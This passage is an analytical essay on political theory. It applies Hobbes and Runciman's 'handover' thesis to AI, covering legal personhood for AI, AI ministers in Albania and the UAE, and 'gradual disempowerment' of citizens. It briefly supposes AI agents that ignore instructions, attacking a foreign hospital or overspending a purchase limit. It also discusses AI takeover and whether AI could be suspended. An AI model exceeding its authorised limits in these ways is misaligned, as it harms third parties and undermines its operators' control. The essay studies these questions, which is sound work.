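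The division of Korea comes close to an experiment. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union split a country with one language and one history, and each half became a modern state with ministries, an army and five-year plans. The Bank of Korea now puts income per person in the North at roughly a thirtieth of the South's. The difference can hardly come from the people, so organisation matters a great deal, as Runciman says. But a modern state alone cannot explain the South's wealth, since the North has one too. Runciman argues that prosperity needs a strong state and independent corporations to hold each other in check. According to Lewis-Kraus, he borrows the phrase "narrow corridor" for this balance from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson.

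Runciman claims only that states and corporations "facilitated" the transformation, and the evidence supports this. It does not support the stronger claims that the handover caused the First Singularity or that another handover should be expected to bring similar benefits.

### Who handed it over?

Runciman writes that "we" built these machines to make our lives safer and healthier. Eagleton asks whether that "we" includes the Indians who died under British colonial rule, or the Native Americans whom settlers massacred. He describes the transfer of power as "not a handover, but a smash-and-grab" for the benefit of a particular class. Donoghue objects more mildly that power shapes states and profit shapes corporations, and that nobody set up either as a tool for human welfare.

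Hobbes answers in chapter 20 of *Leviathan* that a conqueror becomes sovereign when the defeated promise to obey him in return for their lives, and that a promise made out of fear binds as much as any other. Few people would now call that consent. His argument also fails on its own terms for those who never made the promise, or who made it and were killed anyway.

Runciman names colonial exploitation among the horrors of states and corporations, and he told Lewis that the modern state had created the worst wars in history. But acknowledging these harms does not establish who handed over the power. Bengal's farmers did not hand power to the East India Company, which got the right to collect their taxes from an emperor. Many Europeans never chose their states either, and rebelled against taxes and conscription when they could. It is more accurate to say that some people built these machines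 and used them on others, many of whom gradually gained some control, usually by fighting for it.

If the first handover was a bargain, people today can ask whether handing power to AI offers equally good terms, but if rulers and companies imposed much of it, the better question is who is in a position to impose AI on whom.

In a podcast conversation with Runciman, the political theorist Lea Ypi pressed him on whether the state can change, and whether it can be anything other than capitalist. Lewis-Kraus presents her point as a reminder that collective life can take forms other than present-day states and corporations. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue something similar in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). Their examples include settlements in what is now Ukraine, where thousands of people lived together about six thousand years ago and left no clear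 sign of rulers.

Runciman replies to Graeber and Wengrow in a long footnote. His general answer seems to be, in a line Eagleton quotes, that the choice is between "an imperfect state or no state at all". This is not convincing as it stands, because states differ enormously. The two Koreas do, and Britain became in an important sense a different state once every adult could vote. His argument is stronger if he means that communities without states tended to lose wars to communities with them. That would explain why the alternatives to states disappeared, but it would not show that they were worse to live in.

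### Answers and decisions

According to Lewis-Kraus, one of Runciman's few recommendations is to remember the difference between a machine that gives answers and a machine that makes decisions. A driver can ignore a satnav that suggests a left turn, but the barrier at a level crossing decides for her. On this view, AI would be much less dangerous if people treated it as an oracle and made the decisions themselves.

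The two handovers differ because the state received the power to decide without being any cleverer than its citizens, while AI systems offer clever answers but so far mostly lack the authority to impose them. Runciman's worst case is that the state's power and AI's cleverness will combine. As Eagleton reports the argument, giving more political power to AI would bring better answers with less accountability and humanity, while giving more to the public would bring worse answers with more of both.

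The trade-off between accountability and good answers is not that neat. According to Eagleton, Runciman himself grants that the public was right to doubt that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Accountability often improves answers, because people who must explain a decision have a reason to check it. The officials behind Robodebt had little accountability and produced terrible answers.

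Lewis-Kraus doubts that the line between answering and deciding will last, since an answer can quickly lead to a decision. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports, from interviews with British officials, that an Act of Parliament already contains text written by a large language model, and that such systems summarise ministers' briefings. Parliament still formally decided on every word of the Act. But suppose four hundred people object to a planning rule, and the minister reads a system's one-page summary that leaves out the only objection that would have changed her mind. The rule then goes through because of that omission, although the system only answered a question.

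A machine's answer becomes a decision when nobody can really reject it. If a benefits officer has to approve three hundred recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. If she must also write a justification when she disagrees but not when she agrees, she will rarely disagree, though her employer could still accurately say that a human makes every decision.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had just enough time and independence to reject the report. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He was right, and the satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as missiles.

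States have a reason to remove people like Petrov. Runciman told Lewis that nuclear deterrence is a game of chicken, which a player can win by showing that he cannot swerve. A state may frighten its rival more if it visibly leaves fewer people in a position to hesitate. This is a good argument for his claim that relations between states matter most, because two governments that each preferred to keep human judgement could still push each other into giving it up.

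### States against corporations

Runciman thinks states are still stronger than corporations. Even the largest companies, he told Lewis, have neither an army nor a currency, and when Facebook planned a currency called Libra, the US Treasury killed it. That took more than two years.

Events in 2026 mostly support his view. The American government placed export controls on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the New Statesman's *Who owns the future?* (2026), the company's most capable models briefly became unavailable worldwide before officials lifted the controls. The article also mentions proposals, backed by Senator Bernie Sanders among others, for the American public to own up to half of the leading AI companies.

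Mehta (2026), in *As we contemplate possibilities of AI, it is wreaking enduring transformations*, explains why AI companies may find it hard to escape state control. A manufacturer could threaten to move its factories to a cheaper country, and governments had to take the threat seriously. But data centres, chip plants and power supplies tie an AI company to particular places and their laws. He concludes that AI is binding capital to the state again.

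That holds for states that have such companies within their jurisdiction. Britain set up a £500 million fund in April 2026 to invest in its own AI firms, but the New Statesman article reports that more than a third of the companies the fund backed were American-owned and that the government had attached no conditions. When Washington restricted Anthropic, neither British users nor British ministers could do anything about it. Runciman's account of a contest between states and corporations leaves out the relation between states that have AI companies and states that rent AI from those companies.

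### Is "handover" the right word?

Donohoe (2023), then a serving Irish minister, wrote in *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman's The Handover* that states and corporations have no life independent of voters and shareholders. He also pointed out that corporations exist only under laws that states make. If he is right, people handed power to other people, under rules they could change, rather than to machines.

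People have changed many states and corporations. Parliament took India away from the East India Company, and between 1832 and 1928 Britain extended the vote from a small minority of men to every adult. Runciman himself says that corporations are not hard to change. He cites an estimate that a hundred of them are responsible, directly or indirectly, for about 70 per cent of carbon emissions, and thinks it would be easier to change those hundred than the habits of billions of people. The difficulty is political. Kuipers was less sure, because corporations spend money on influencing the people who would vote for new laws, and he left open whether people still had the power to change them.

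The word "handover" seems accurate for a single person, who cannot cancel her country's debts or end its wars, and whose vote makes almost no difference to what it does. It is misleading for a whole people, who have many times taken back parts of the power they gave their institutions, though slowly and with difficulty. It helped that human beings held every post, because a clerk could leak a document, a soldier could refuse to fire, and a minister could lose his seat.

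This is Lewis-Kraus's main reservation. States may be persons without scruples, but the people who run them can in principle hear an appeal, whereas an AI that was indifferent to human beings would not be open to one. Runciman thinks those who worry most about AI overestimate what intelligence can do, and he told Lewis that if killer robots ever do come for us, it will be because people lost control of their states and corporations. That may well be true, but it concerns how the disaster would begin and doesn't really answer Lewis-Kraus's point about whether anyone could stop it afterwards.

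The appeal can fail with human officials too, as it did for years under Robodebt, but those officials could at least have listened. The historian Jill Lepore is more hopeful than Runciman about recent automation. Penguin's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), the publisher's account of her book, says she argues that individuals, societies and ideas drive history, not machines, and that people can undo everything destructive that the builders of the "Artificial State" have done. Runciman has not given up hope either. TUM's *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman* (2024), a notice for his lecture in Munich, says that the checks on governments and corporations must also apply to AI, and that people should not abandon human judgement.

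Whether people can reverse the handover depends on who still holds positions in these institutions. Kuipers imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or shareholders. He thought companies that saw human work purely as a cost might reasonably aim for this. Nobody inside such a firm could be ashamed of an order or leak it to a newspaper, so reform would have to come from outside, through the law.

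## Whether a machine can act for a state or a corporation

Kuipers's imaginary firm, with no human workers or shareholders, would still have to sign leases, pay tax and answer lawsuits, and something would have to do this in its name. In Hobbes's account of representation, an AI system might fill any of four positions: the thing represented, like the bridge; the actor who represents it; the author who gives the actor authority; or, in a state, the sovereign. A system that can fill one of these positions may be unable to fill another.

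### A machine with a guardian

Hobbes thought an overseer could represent a bridge, provided only that its owner appointed him and a government upheld the appointment. A legislature could therefore already give an AI system a guardian with power to hold money and go to court in its name. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River two such guardians in 2017, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori tribes of the river.

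Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that lawyers speak loosely when they call a river a legal person. In their view, the legal person is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river would still exist if Parliament abolished the organisation. If they are right, appointing a guardian for an AI system would create a new legal person separate from the software, which would remain a thing that the guardian looks after. That is close to Hobbes's view of the bridge.

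People injured by an AI system can already sue its owner or maker, so the system need not be a legal person for them to have somebody to sue, and making it one might get in their way. Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is a legal person but owns nothing. Its manufacturer could tell an accident victim to claim from the car. The European Parliament asked in 2017 for a study of "electronic persons" but concluded in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality. The critics of legal personality seem right about commercial systems. A river needs a guardian because the people who profit from it may not look after it, whereas a commercial AI system has an owner who profits from it and can be made to pay for the damage it causes.

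### Machines that make contracts

An actor needs a commission and must be bound by it. An AI agent easily meets the first requirement, since a company can tell it what to buy and how much to spend. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets two programs make a contract even if no human knew about it at the time. Chesterman explains that the law treats such a program as an extension of its user, who is bound by its errors as if the user had made them.

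The second requirement is harder for a machine to meet. Hobbes's steward may have to answer for an unauthorised sale himself. Suppose a company tells its AI agent to buy up to £10,000 of paper, and the agent orders £40,000 worth. If a human employee had placed the order, the company would have to pay only if it had led the seller to think he had authority. Otherwise the seller could sue the employee. Nobody can sue the AI agent, so either the company or the seller has to bear the loss. Putting it on the company is usually fair, because the company chose the agent and could have capped its spending.

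Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards, which was against the airline's policy. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. The tribunal said Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission.

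In a harder case, from Singapore, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange in 2017 led a trading firm's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that the firm had taken advantage of an obvious mistake. In 2020 the Court of Appeal based its decision on what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, and held that the trades should stand. That test works for a program that always does what its author laid down, but an AI agent may bargain in ways that nobody wrote into it. A court would then have to ask what the agent's user knew, or could have found out, while it was trading.

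When a machine causes harm, lawyers also look for a person who is responsible. Alexander and colleagues note that manufacturers are responsible for defective products and owners for dangerous animals, and that lawyers call an event an act of God if nobody is responsible. The responsibility gap that Matthias described would lie between these categories.

AI agents already do everything a customer needs from a representative, which supports the case for machine actors. Critics can object that Hobbes's actor is himself a person, who can refuse a commission or be held responsible for exceeding it, whereas present AI systems have the legal standing of a tool.

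### When a machine's act is the state's

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers set up by the United Nations, published rules on when states are responsible to one another. The rules are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept many of them. A state is responsible for what its organs do, including its ministries, courts and armed forces. It is also responsible for the acts of private bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and of people who act on its instructions or under its control.

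Unlike Hobbes's farmer, a state is responsible for officials who exceed their orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. In 1914 Mexican officers demanded money from a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and shot him when he did not pay. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their position to commit the crime, even though nobody had authorised it.

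Suppose a navy sends out an unmanned patrol boat programmed to fire only when fired on. The boat mistakes a flare for a shot and sinks a neighbour's fishing vessel. The boat is not an organ of the state, but the navy is, and the boat is the navy's equipment. The neighbour does not have to prove that any officer wanted the vessel sunk.

In its commentary on the rules, the Commission wrote that an act of the state must involve some action or omission by a human being or group. The decision to send the boat seems to be enough. The link between the boat's conduct and a human decision would be weaker if the boat had been patrolling for years, had changed its behaviour through learning, and had stayed in service after every officer who approved it had left. Even then, somebody in the navy could have recalled it, and not doing so would count as an omission.

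Private suppliers are a bigger problem. Suppose a ministry hires a firm to guard its networks, and the firm's AI agents ignore their instructions and attack a foreign hospital's computers. If the law gave the firm governmental authority, the state would be responsible even for acts that exceeded the firm's orders. If the firm were an ordinary contractor, the ministry could argue that the attack was outside its control.

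A state's responsibility can also depend on intent. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and a targeting program has no such intent unless the people who use it do. Without that intent, the state may still have broken another duty. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had not committed genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to prevent it.

### Machines and the decision to go to war

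In *Computer says, “war”?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) discuss how AI may affect decisions to start wars, rather than its use in battlefield weapons. They describe two ways this could happen. Automated defences could start the fighting themselves, for instance if two countries' drones reacted to each other or a program retaliated against a cyberattack. Or a system could predict what an enemy will do and recommend a response, leaving the decision to people.

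If automated defences began a war, it would still be the state's act, for the same reasons that the sinking of the fishing vessel was. Erskine had already warned that an officer may come to feel that a machine made his decision. She and Miller extend the warning to leaders who decide on war, especially those who mistake a fluent answer for a considered judgement. They say that language models "always make things up" and that the result only sometimes matches reality. That claim is too sweeping for systems that search documents and check their answers, but the warning does not depend on it, because a president who orders an attack has made the decision even when the advice was excellent.

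Erskine and Miller call the direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", because governments already rely on it elsewhere and fear falling behind their rivals. They also point to agreements that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made in late 2024 to open their models to American defence agencies. They think such agreements make a state's use of force depend on private systems.

Governments have paid more attention to AI in weapons than to AI that gives advice. A non-binding declaration on military AI, which 51 countries had signed by November 2023, deals almost entirely with weapons. In 2024, 61 states supported a broader document, also non-binding, drawn up in Seoul, which mentions the risk that AI could lower the threshold for conflict.

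States agree more about nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep human control over their use, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should make the decision to use them. These pledges are some evidence against "inevitable", since they show that rivals can turn down a possible advantage. But they are narrow, because a president with six minutes to decide and only a machine's summary to go on would still be keeping the pledge if he gave the order himself.

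### Promises of its own

An author has to be able to make a covenant. Hobbes argues in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that nobody can make one with an animal, because it does not understand speech and so can neither accept a right nor transfer one. This argument no longer clearly excludes machines. An AI agent can read an offer, ask for better terms or refuse it, and developers may be able to train it to keep agreements more reliably than most people do.

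Hobbes, however, required anyone making a covenant to have a right to give up. Alexander and colleagues find that AI systems count as objects, without rights of their own, wherever lawmakers or courts have settled the matter. An author must also have a reason to keep the covenant, which for Hobbes was usually fear of the consequences of breaking it, and an AI agent with no property has nothing to lose. It may be unclear which agent made the promise, since a firm can run a thousand copies of a system at once and replace them all within days.

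A defender could reply that a state can supply what is missing by registering each agent under its own name and requiring it to hold money that a court could seize. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest something similar in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They call personhood a "flexible bundle of obligations" that societies confer to solve practical problems and can divide up. A society could make an AI agent a party to contracts, and penalise it for breaking them, without first settling whether it is conscious. Dewey reached much the same conclusion about corporations in 1926, and it seems right for contracts.

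Chesterman notes that some writers have looked for a precedent for AI agents in Roman slavery. A master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*, and creditors could then claim from the master only up to the value of the fund. If he had put the slave in charge of a shop, he was liable for all the shop's debts. Today's law treats the user of an AI agent like the shop owner, whereas giving the agent a fund would limit the user's liability to the value of the fund.

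The size of the fund therefore affects whether a firm takes precautions. Suppose a delivery firm uses an AI agent to run its vans. Each year there is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that does £1 million of harm, and a safety check costing £30,000 a year would prevent it. If the firm has to pay for all the harm, going without the check costs it £100,000 a year on average, so it buys the check. If victims can claim only from the agent's fund of £50,000, going without the check costs the firm £5,000 a year on average, so it doesn't buy it. The check is worth buying only if the fund is larger than £300,000.

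Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now. He thinks the comparison with companies fails because a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to human beings. He would rather strengthen existing rules, for example by requiring users to carry insurance or set money aside for the harm their systems may do.

### Persons the state creates and persons it recognises

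Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, distinguish two ways of becoming a legal person. A state creates a company by registering it and can dissolve it, whereas a birth certificate records a person who already exists and would still be a person if it were cancelled. Gierke said that the law recognises corporations too, rather than creating them, so Alexander and Simon side with his opponents.

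Alexander and Simon use the distinction to answer people who fear that rights for AI would stop governments from shutting down a dangerous system. If the system is a company, they say, the government can already shut it down by dissolving the company. The question is difficult only for a system that the state would have to recognise, as it recognises a human being. The usual criteria for this are sentience and a capacity for self-governance, and Alexander and Simon judge that present language models do not meet them.

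They argue that American law would still let a government suspend a future system that did meet them. The government would have to store the system so that it could be restarted, and somebody would have to review the suspension periodically. The law already allows quarantine and pretrial detention on similar terms. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. The legal argument is persuasive, but it depends on the reviews being genuine, because a suspension that nobody ever lifts is much the same as a deletion.

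Dissolving a company removes its name from a register and ends its right to own property, but it does not stop a program running on rented computers in another country. The corporations Hobbes knew needed people to carry on their business, and a government could arrest those people.

### Companies without members

A program may already be able to get most of what a company has without any new law. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, summarises a 2016 argument by the American law professor Shawn Bayern that US statutes on limited liability companies do not explicitly require a human to make the decisions.

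In Bayern's method, a woman sets up a company with herself as its only member. She signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides, transfers some money to the company and then resigns. This leaves the program in control of a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue. In many states a company dissolves after ninety days without members, but Bayern read this as a default rule that the agreement can override. On his reading, the company would continue without members, unlike Blackstone's college, which ended when its last member died.

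The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern had misread the statutes, which assume that a company has members. A judge might well agree, since the legislators who wrote them were hardly thinking of software. Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, thought in 2017 that Bayern was probably right about the law, and found this alarming. He called such companies "algorithmic entities" and expected them to appeal to criminals, who could set one up so that there was nobody to arrest. States compete for company registrations and usually recognise each other's companies, so one lax state might be enough to let these companies operate in others.

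Brensing, who favours legal personhood for AI, thinks later rules have partly addressed LoPucki's concerns. He cites American and European laws that make companies disclose who ultimately owns or controls them. The American example gives his view limited support, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Brensing says no country has passed a law aimed specifically at companies run by algorithms.

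He himself proposes putting each AI system in a company with a limited purpose, owned by a holding company that humans control and that is ultimately liable. He says a trial with European limited companies is in preparation. The arrangement would avoid most of the dangers LoPucki describes, but mainly because it restores the members, and the result is not very different from an ordinary subsidiary.

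Bayern's company, if it is lawful, is a problem for Chesterman. Legally it would be a company like any other, but nobody could trace its decisions to shareholders or directors. The founder is the obvious person to hold responsible, because she wrote the agreement and chose the program. Holding her responsible would work for a few years, but the company could outlive her, as the bonds of 1752 outlived everyone who bought them.

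### Albania's minister and the Emirates' adviser

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI "minister" meant to reduce corruption by handling public procurement. Diella had begun that January as a virtual assistant on the government's website. The presidential decree that appointed the cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for its functioning. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down that provision and a related one.

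The court dismissed their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as an AI platform and a tool for processing procurement data, without legal personality or the ability to act independently. The court did not regard Diella as a member of the cabinet. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it reasoned that the rules on who may become a minister therefore did not apply. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

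Diella remains in place, but the court did not approve the appointment. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the court dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition had raised. The court added that AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, and that responsibility stays with the official or body that holds the power by law. So a builder who loses a contract because of Diella's analysis should challenge the public body that awarded it.

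Diella, Albania's AI minister, is more like a mask, Hobbes's first meaning of "person", than a minister. Its face and voice belong to an actor, Anila Bisha, who sued the government. *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (Tirana Times, 2026) reports that Bisha says she agreed to appear only as the website's assistant, and that she asked the court to suspend Diella until it ruled. The government called the lawsuit meaningless. Prime Minister Edi Rama once joked that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father", a description closer to its legal position than the title of minister.

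In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026 and would also sit on the boards of federal bodies (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). In September 2026 the cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Advisor, made up of 32 specialised systems that assess proposals and make recommendations (WAM, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, 2026).

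An advisory member is a counsellor in Hobbes's sense. For Hobbes, a counsellor has to give reasons why his advice is good for the person he advises, whereas a commander need give no reason beyond his own will. Under the Emirates' constitution, ministers must be citizens and are jointly answerable to the president and the council of rulers, so they remain responsible for decisions based on bad advice. An Emirati expert quoted in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) also said that the system would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability.

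Hobbes's advice to hear counsellors separately would help only if the 32 advisers could differ. If they all run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

At the same September meeting the cabinet also approved a system, supported by AI agents, for issuing cabinet decisions "within a governed framework". An agent that only drafts a decision is still a counsellor, but one that issues it is closer to an actor. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that in November the cabinet adopted a strategy to move half of all government operations and services to AI agents. Many of these agents will presumably deal directly with the public.

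### A machine as sovereign

In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says the sovereign must be one man or an assembly. Not all of his reasons exclude a machine. Being unable to make covenants would not disqualify an AI system, because Hobbes's sovereign makes none with his subjects. Poor judgement would not disqualify it either, since a crown can pass to an infant, with a regent governing in the child's name. A country could make a program sovereign on the same terms, but a regent would govern for it.

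A defender of machine rule would want the program to govern by itself. He could point out that Hobbes values a sovereign mainly for ending disputes, and that Hobbes recommends drawing lots, in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, for things that people can neither divide nor share. He could then argue that a program that took both sides' arguments into account and was not influenced by bribes would be better than a lottery.

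Present AI systems are hard to treat as sovereigns in Hobbes's sense, because somebody can rewrite their instructions or shut down the computers they run on. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people who set a judge over the sovereign, with power to punish him, have made a new sovereign. If a country's ruling program depended on a company's engineers, Hobbes would probably look for the sovereign among the engineers or whoever gave them orders.

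Punishment is a further obstacle. Hobbes holds in chapter 28 that subjects do not give the sovereign the right to punish them, because nobody can bind himself not to resist violence. Subjects lay down their natural right to do whatever they think necessary to preserve themselves, but the sovereign keeps his, and this is why he may punish them. A program has no life to preserve, so it has no such right to keep. It could work out the proper sentence for every crime, but on Hobbes's theory it would need a human sovereign's authority to carry one out.

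## States that no longer need their subjects' cooperation

Hobbes's sovereign has to be a man or an assembly, but his theory would allow a human sovereign to use machines for everything else. Rulers have always needed other people to collect taxes, guard prisons and fight, and several writers have concluded that rulers therefore depend on the people they rule.

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written about 1552 and circulated privately in his lifetime, the French judge Étienne de La Boétie asked why so many people obey one man who has only two eyes and two hands. He answered that they lend him theirs, so they can bring him down without violence if they stop serving him. He argued that a tyrant is kept in power by four or five favourites, not by guards and sentries. In his account, six hundred people profit under the favourites and hand out posts and money to six thousand more.

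The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that because the governed are always the stronger side, "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, he wrote, but he had to lead his guards like men, by their opinion.

Hobbes also thought that rulers depend on their subjects' cooperation. In his dialogue *Behemoth*, he writes that the power of the mighty rests only on "the opinion and belief of the people". One speaker asks what can make people obey the laws if they do not know their duty. An army might, he says, "but what shall force the army?" He recalls the janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's own infantry, who killed Osman II in 1622.

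These writers differ over how many people a ruler needs. La Boétie calls on everybody to stop serving the ruler, although his own account suggests that a few thousand accomplices would be enough to keep him in power. Hume's emperor could rule with the support of his guards alone.

### What a subject may refuse

In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes lists orders that a subject may disobey. Even a man whom the sovereign has justly condemned may refuse to kill or wound himself, or to go without food or medicine. Nobody has to confess to a crime without a promise of pardon. The sovereign may put a soldier to death for refusing to fight, but the soldier does no injustice by refusing if he sends a capable substitute. Hobbes also makes allowance for timid men, and says that soldiers who run away out of fear act dishonourably but not unjustly.

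These liberties have limits. A man who enlists or takes the army's money can no longer plead timidity, and when defending the state requires everyone who can bear arms, all of them must fight. Subjects may refuse other dangerous orders unless refusing would defeat the purpose for which people set up the sovereign. These duties end once the sovereign can no longer protect his subjects.

A robot that fights well would presumably count as a capable substitute. If the government sent one in place of every conscript, timid men would welcome it, and Hobbes could hardly object. But hopeless wars sometimes end because conscripts run away, and robots would not run because they have no lives to preserve.

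Hobbes thought a king would look after his subjects because he needed them. In chapter 19 he writes that "no king can be rich, nor glorious, nor secure" if his subjects are poor or weak. He offers this as an argument for monarchy, but it depends on where kings get their money and soldiers. The whole case for the ruler's dependence can be set out in five steps:

1. A ruler can govern only if somebody enforces his orders, runs his offices and pays for both.
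2. That work takes a large number of his subjects. (AI members would remove this premise.)
3. Subjects who think badly enough of him can refuse to do it.
4. If enough of them refuse, he has to give way or fall.
5. So a ruler who wants to keep power has to treat many of his subjects at least tolerably.

If AI systems did the work, subjects could still refuse to do it, but their refusal would cost the ruler nothing.

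### When soldiers change sides

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected evidence on refusal in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each with at least a thousand participants, that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns reached their goals 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

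Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan argue that peaceful campaigns attract more people, including relatives of soldiers and officials, because they are easier to join. They estimated that the largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60 per cent chance of producing defections in the security forces, and that defections made success much more likely. When protesters surrounded the Serbian parliament in October 2000, police ignored orders to shoot. Chenoweth quotes one officer who said he knew his children were in the crowd.

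The figures are not conclusive. Soldiers often desert a government because it is already losing, so defection is partly a result of a campaign's success. Roughly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without defections, which suggests that strikes and boycotts also matter. Peaceful campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of those since 2010 had succeeded, partly because they were smaller.

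All these campaigns faced human soldiers, so the data can only indicate how much protection people would lose if machines replaced those soldiers. Bahrain is a closer parallel to a state that relies on machines. In early 2011 a large part of its mostly Shia population joined protests against a Sunni monarchy. The government had recruited many of its police from Sunni communities abroad, and in March it brought in Saudi and Emirati forces. The security forces stayed loyal and the protests failed. Few of the foreign police would have had children among the protesters, but unlike machines they could resign, and one small country proves little.

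### States that need little tax

Oil gives a rough test of what happens when a state does not need its subjects' money. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. After allowing for income, religion and earlier level of democracy, he found that countries that relied heavily on oil exports tended to be less democratic. By his estimate, a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 lost about 1.5 points.

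Ross argued that a government with oil money can tax lightly and spend generously, so people demand less say in what it does. It can also pay for more police. His later paper, *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), found that countries tended to become more democratic when taxes were high compared with the services people got in return, but not when they were merely high compared with income. This suggests that people object more to getting little for their taxes than to high taxes themselves.

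Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that comparing countries with one another is misleading, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in much besides oil. They followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found no sign that oil made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil fields and started keeping most of the profit. That seems plausible, and if they are right, AI wealth would matter most to democracy where the government collects it directly.

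Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so oil money probably does more to keep autocrats in power than to create them. That is somewhat reassuring for existing democracies, but Norway still needed Norwegians to work in its ministries, police and army, and most of them still paid tax. A state run by AI might need neither its citizens' money nor their work, and no oil state has been in that position.

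### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from oil to AI. They argue that people keep a state working in their interest both explicitly, as when they vote, and implicitly, because the state depends on their labour, taxes and military service. This dependence gives the state reason to educate them and give them rights. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may be more important, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

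In this account, a state can stop needing its subjects' cooperation even if every AI system does what its operator asks and nobody plans the change. A ministry replaces clerks because software is cheaper and takes no bribes, and an army replaces soldiers because a rival army has done so. Once most revenue comes from taxing AI profits, a government gains less by educating children. A police force that can predict unrest can also stop a peaceful protest before it starts. Elections continue, but the winners ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

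Obvious remedies may replace one problem with another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would go hungry, but the government would gain the economic leverage that citizens used to have over it. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a model in which wages rise for a time, then collapse as machines take over the last tasks. If that is right, workers would feel most secure shortly before they lost their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the decline in human influence, for instance by tracking the share of large corporate decisions made by AI systems, but admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping it.

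Their history is a little too kind to states. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom they cite, argues that many governments built primary schools after internal conflicts to teach the poor to obey. That supports the claim that states educated people because they needed something from them. But those states needed obedience, and teaching people to obey is a doubtful example of a state serving their interests.

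*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human beings steadily lose power. The assumption is open to doubt, because AI companies need customers, building permits and electricity from societies whose people can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues themselves put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of the American economy, so mass unemployment would hurt the companies too. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI firms may come to trade mostly with one another. That is more plausible late in the process than in its first years, when people could still interrupt it.

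### Coups without conspirators

Rulers can lose power faster in a coup, and coups have usually needed many people to carry them out. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

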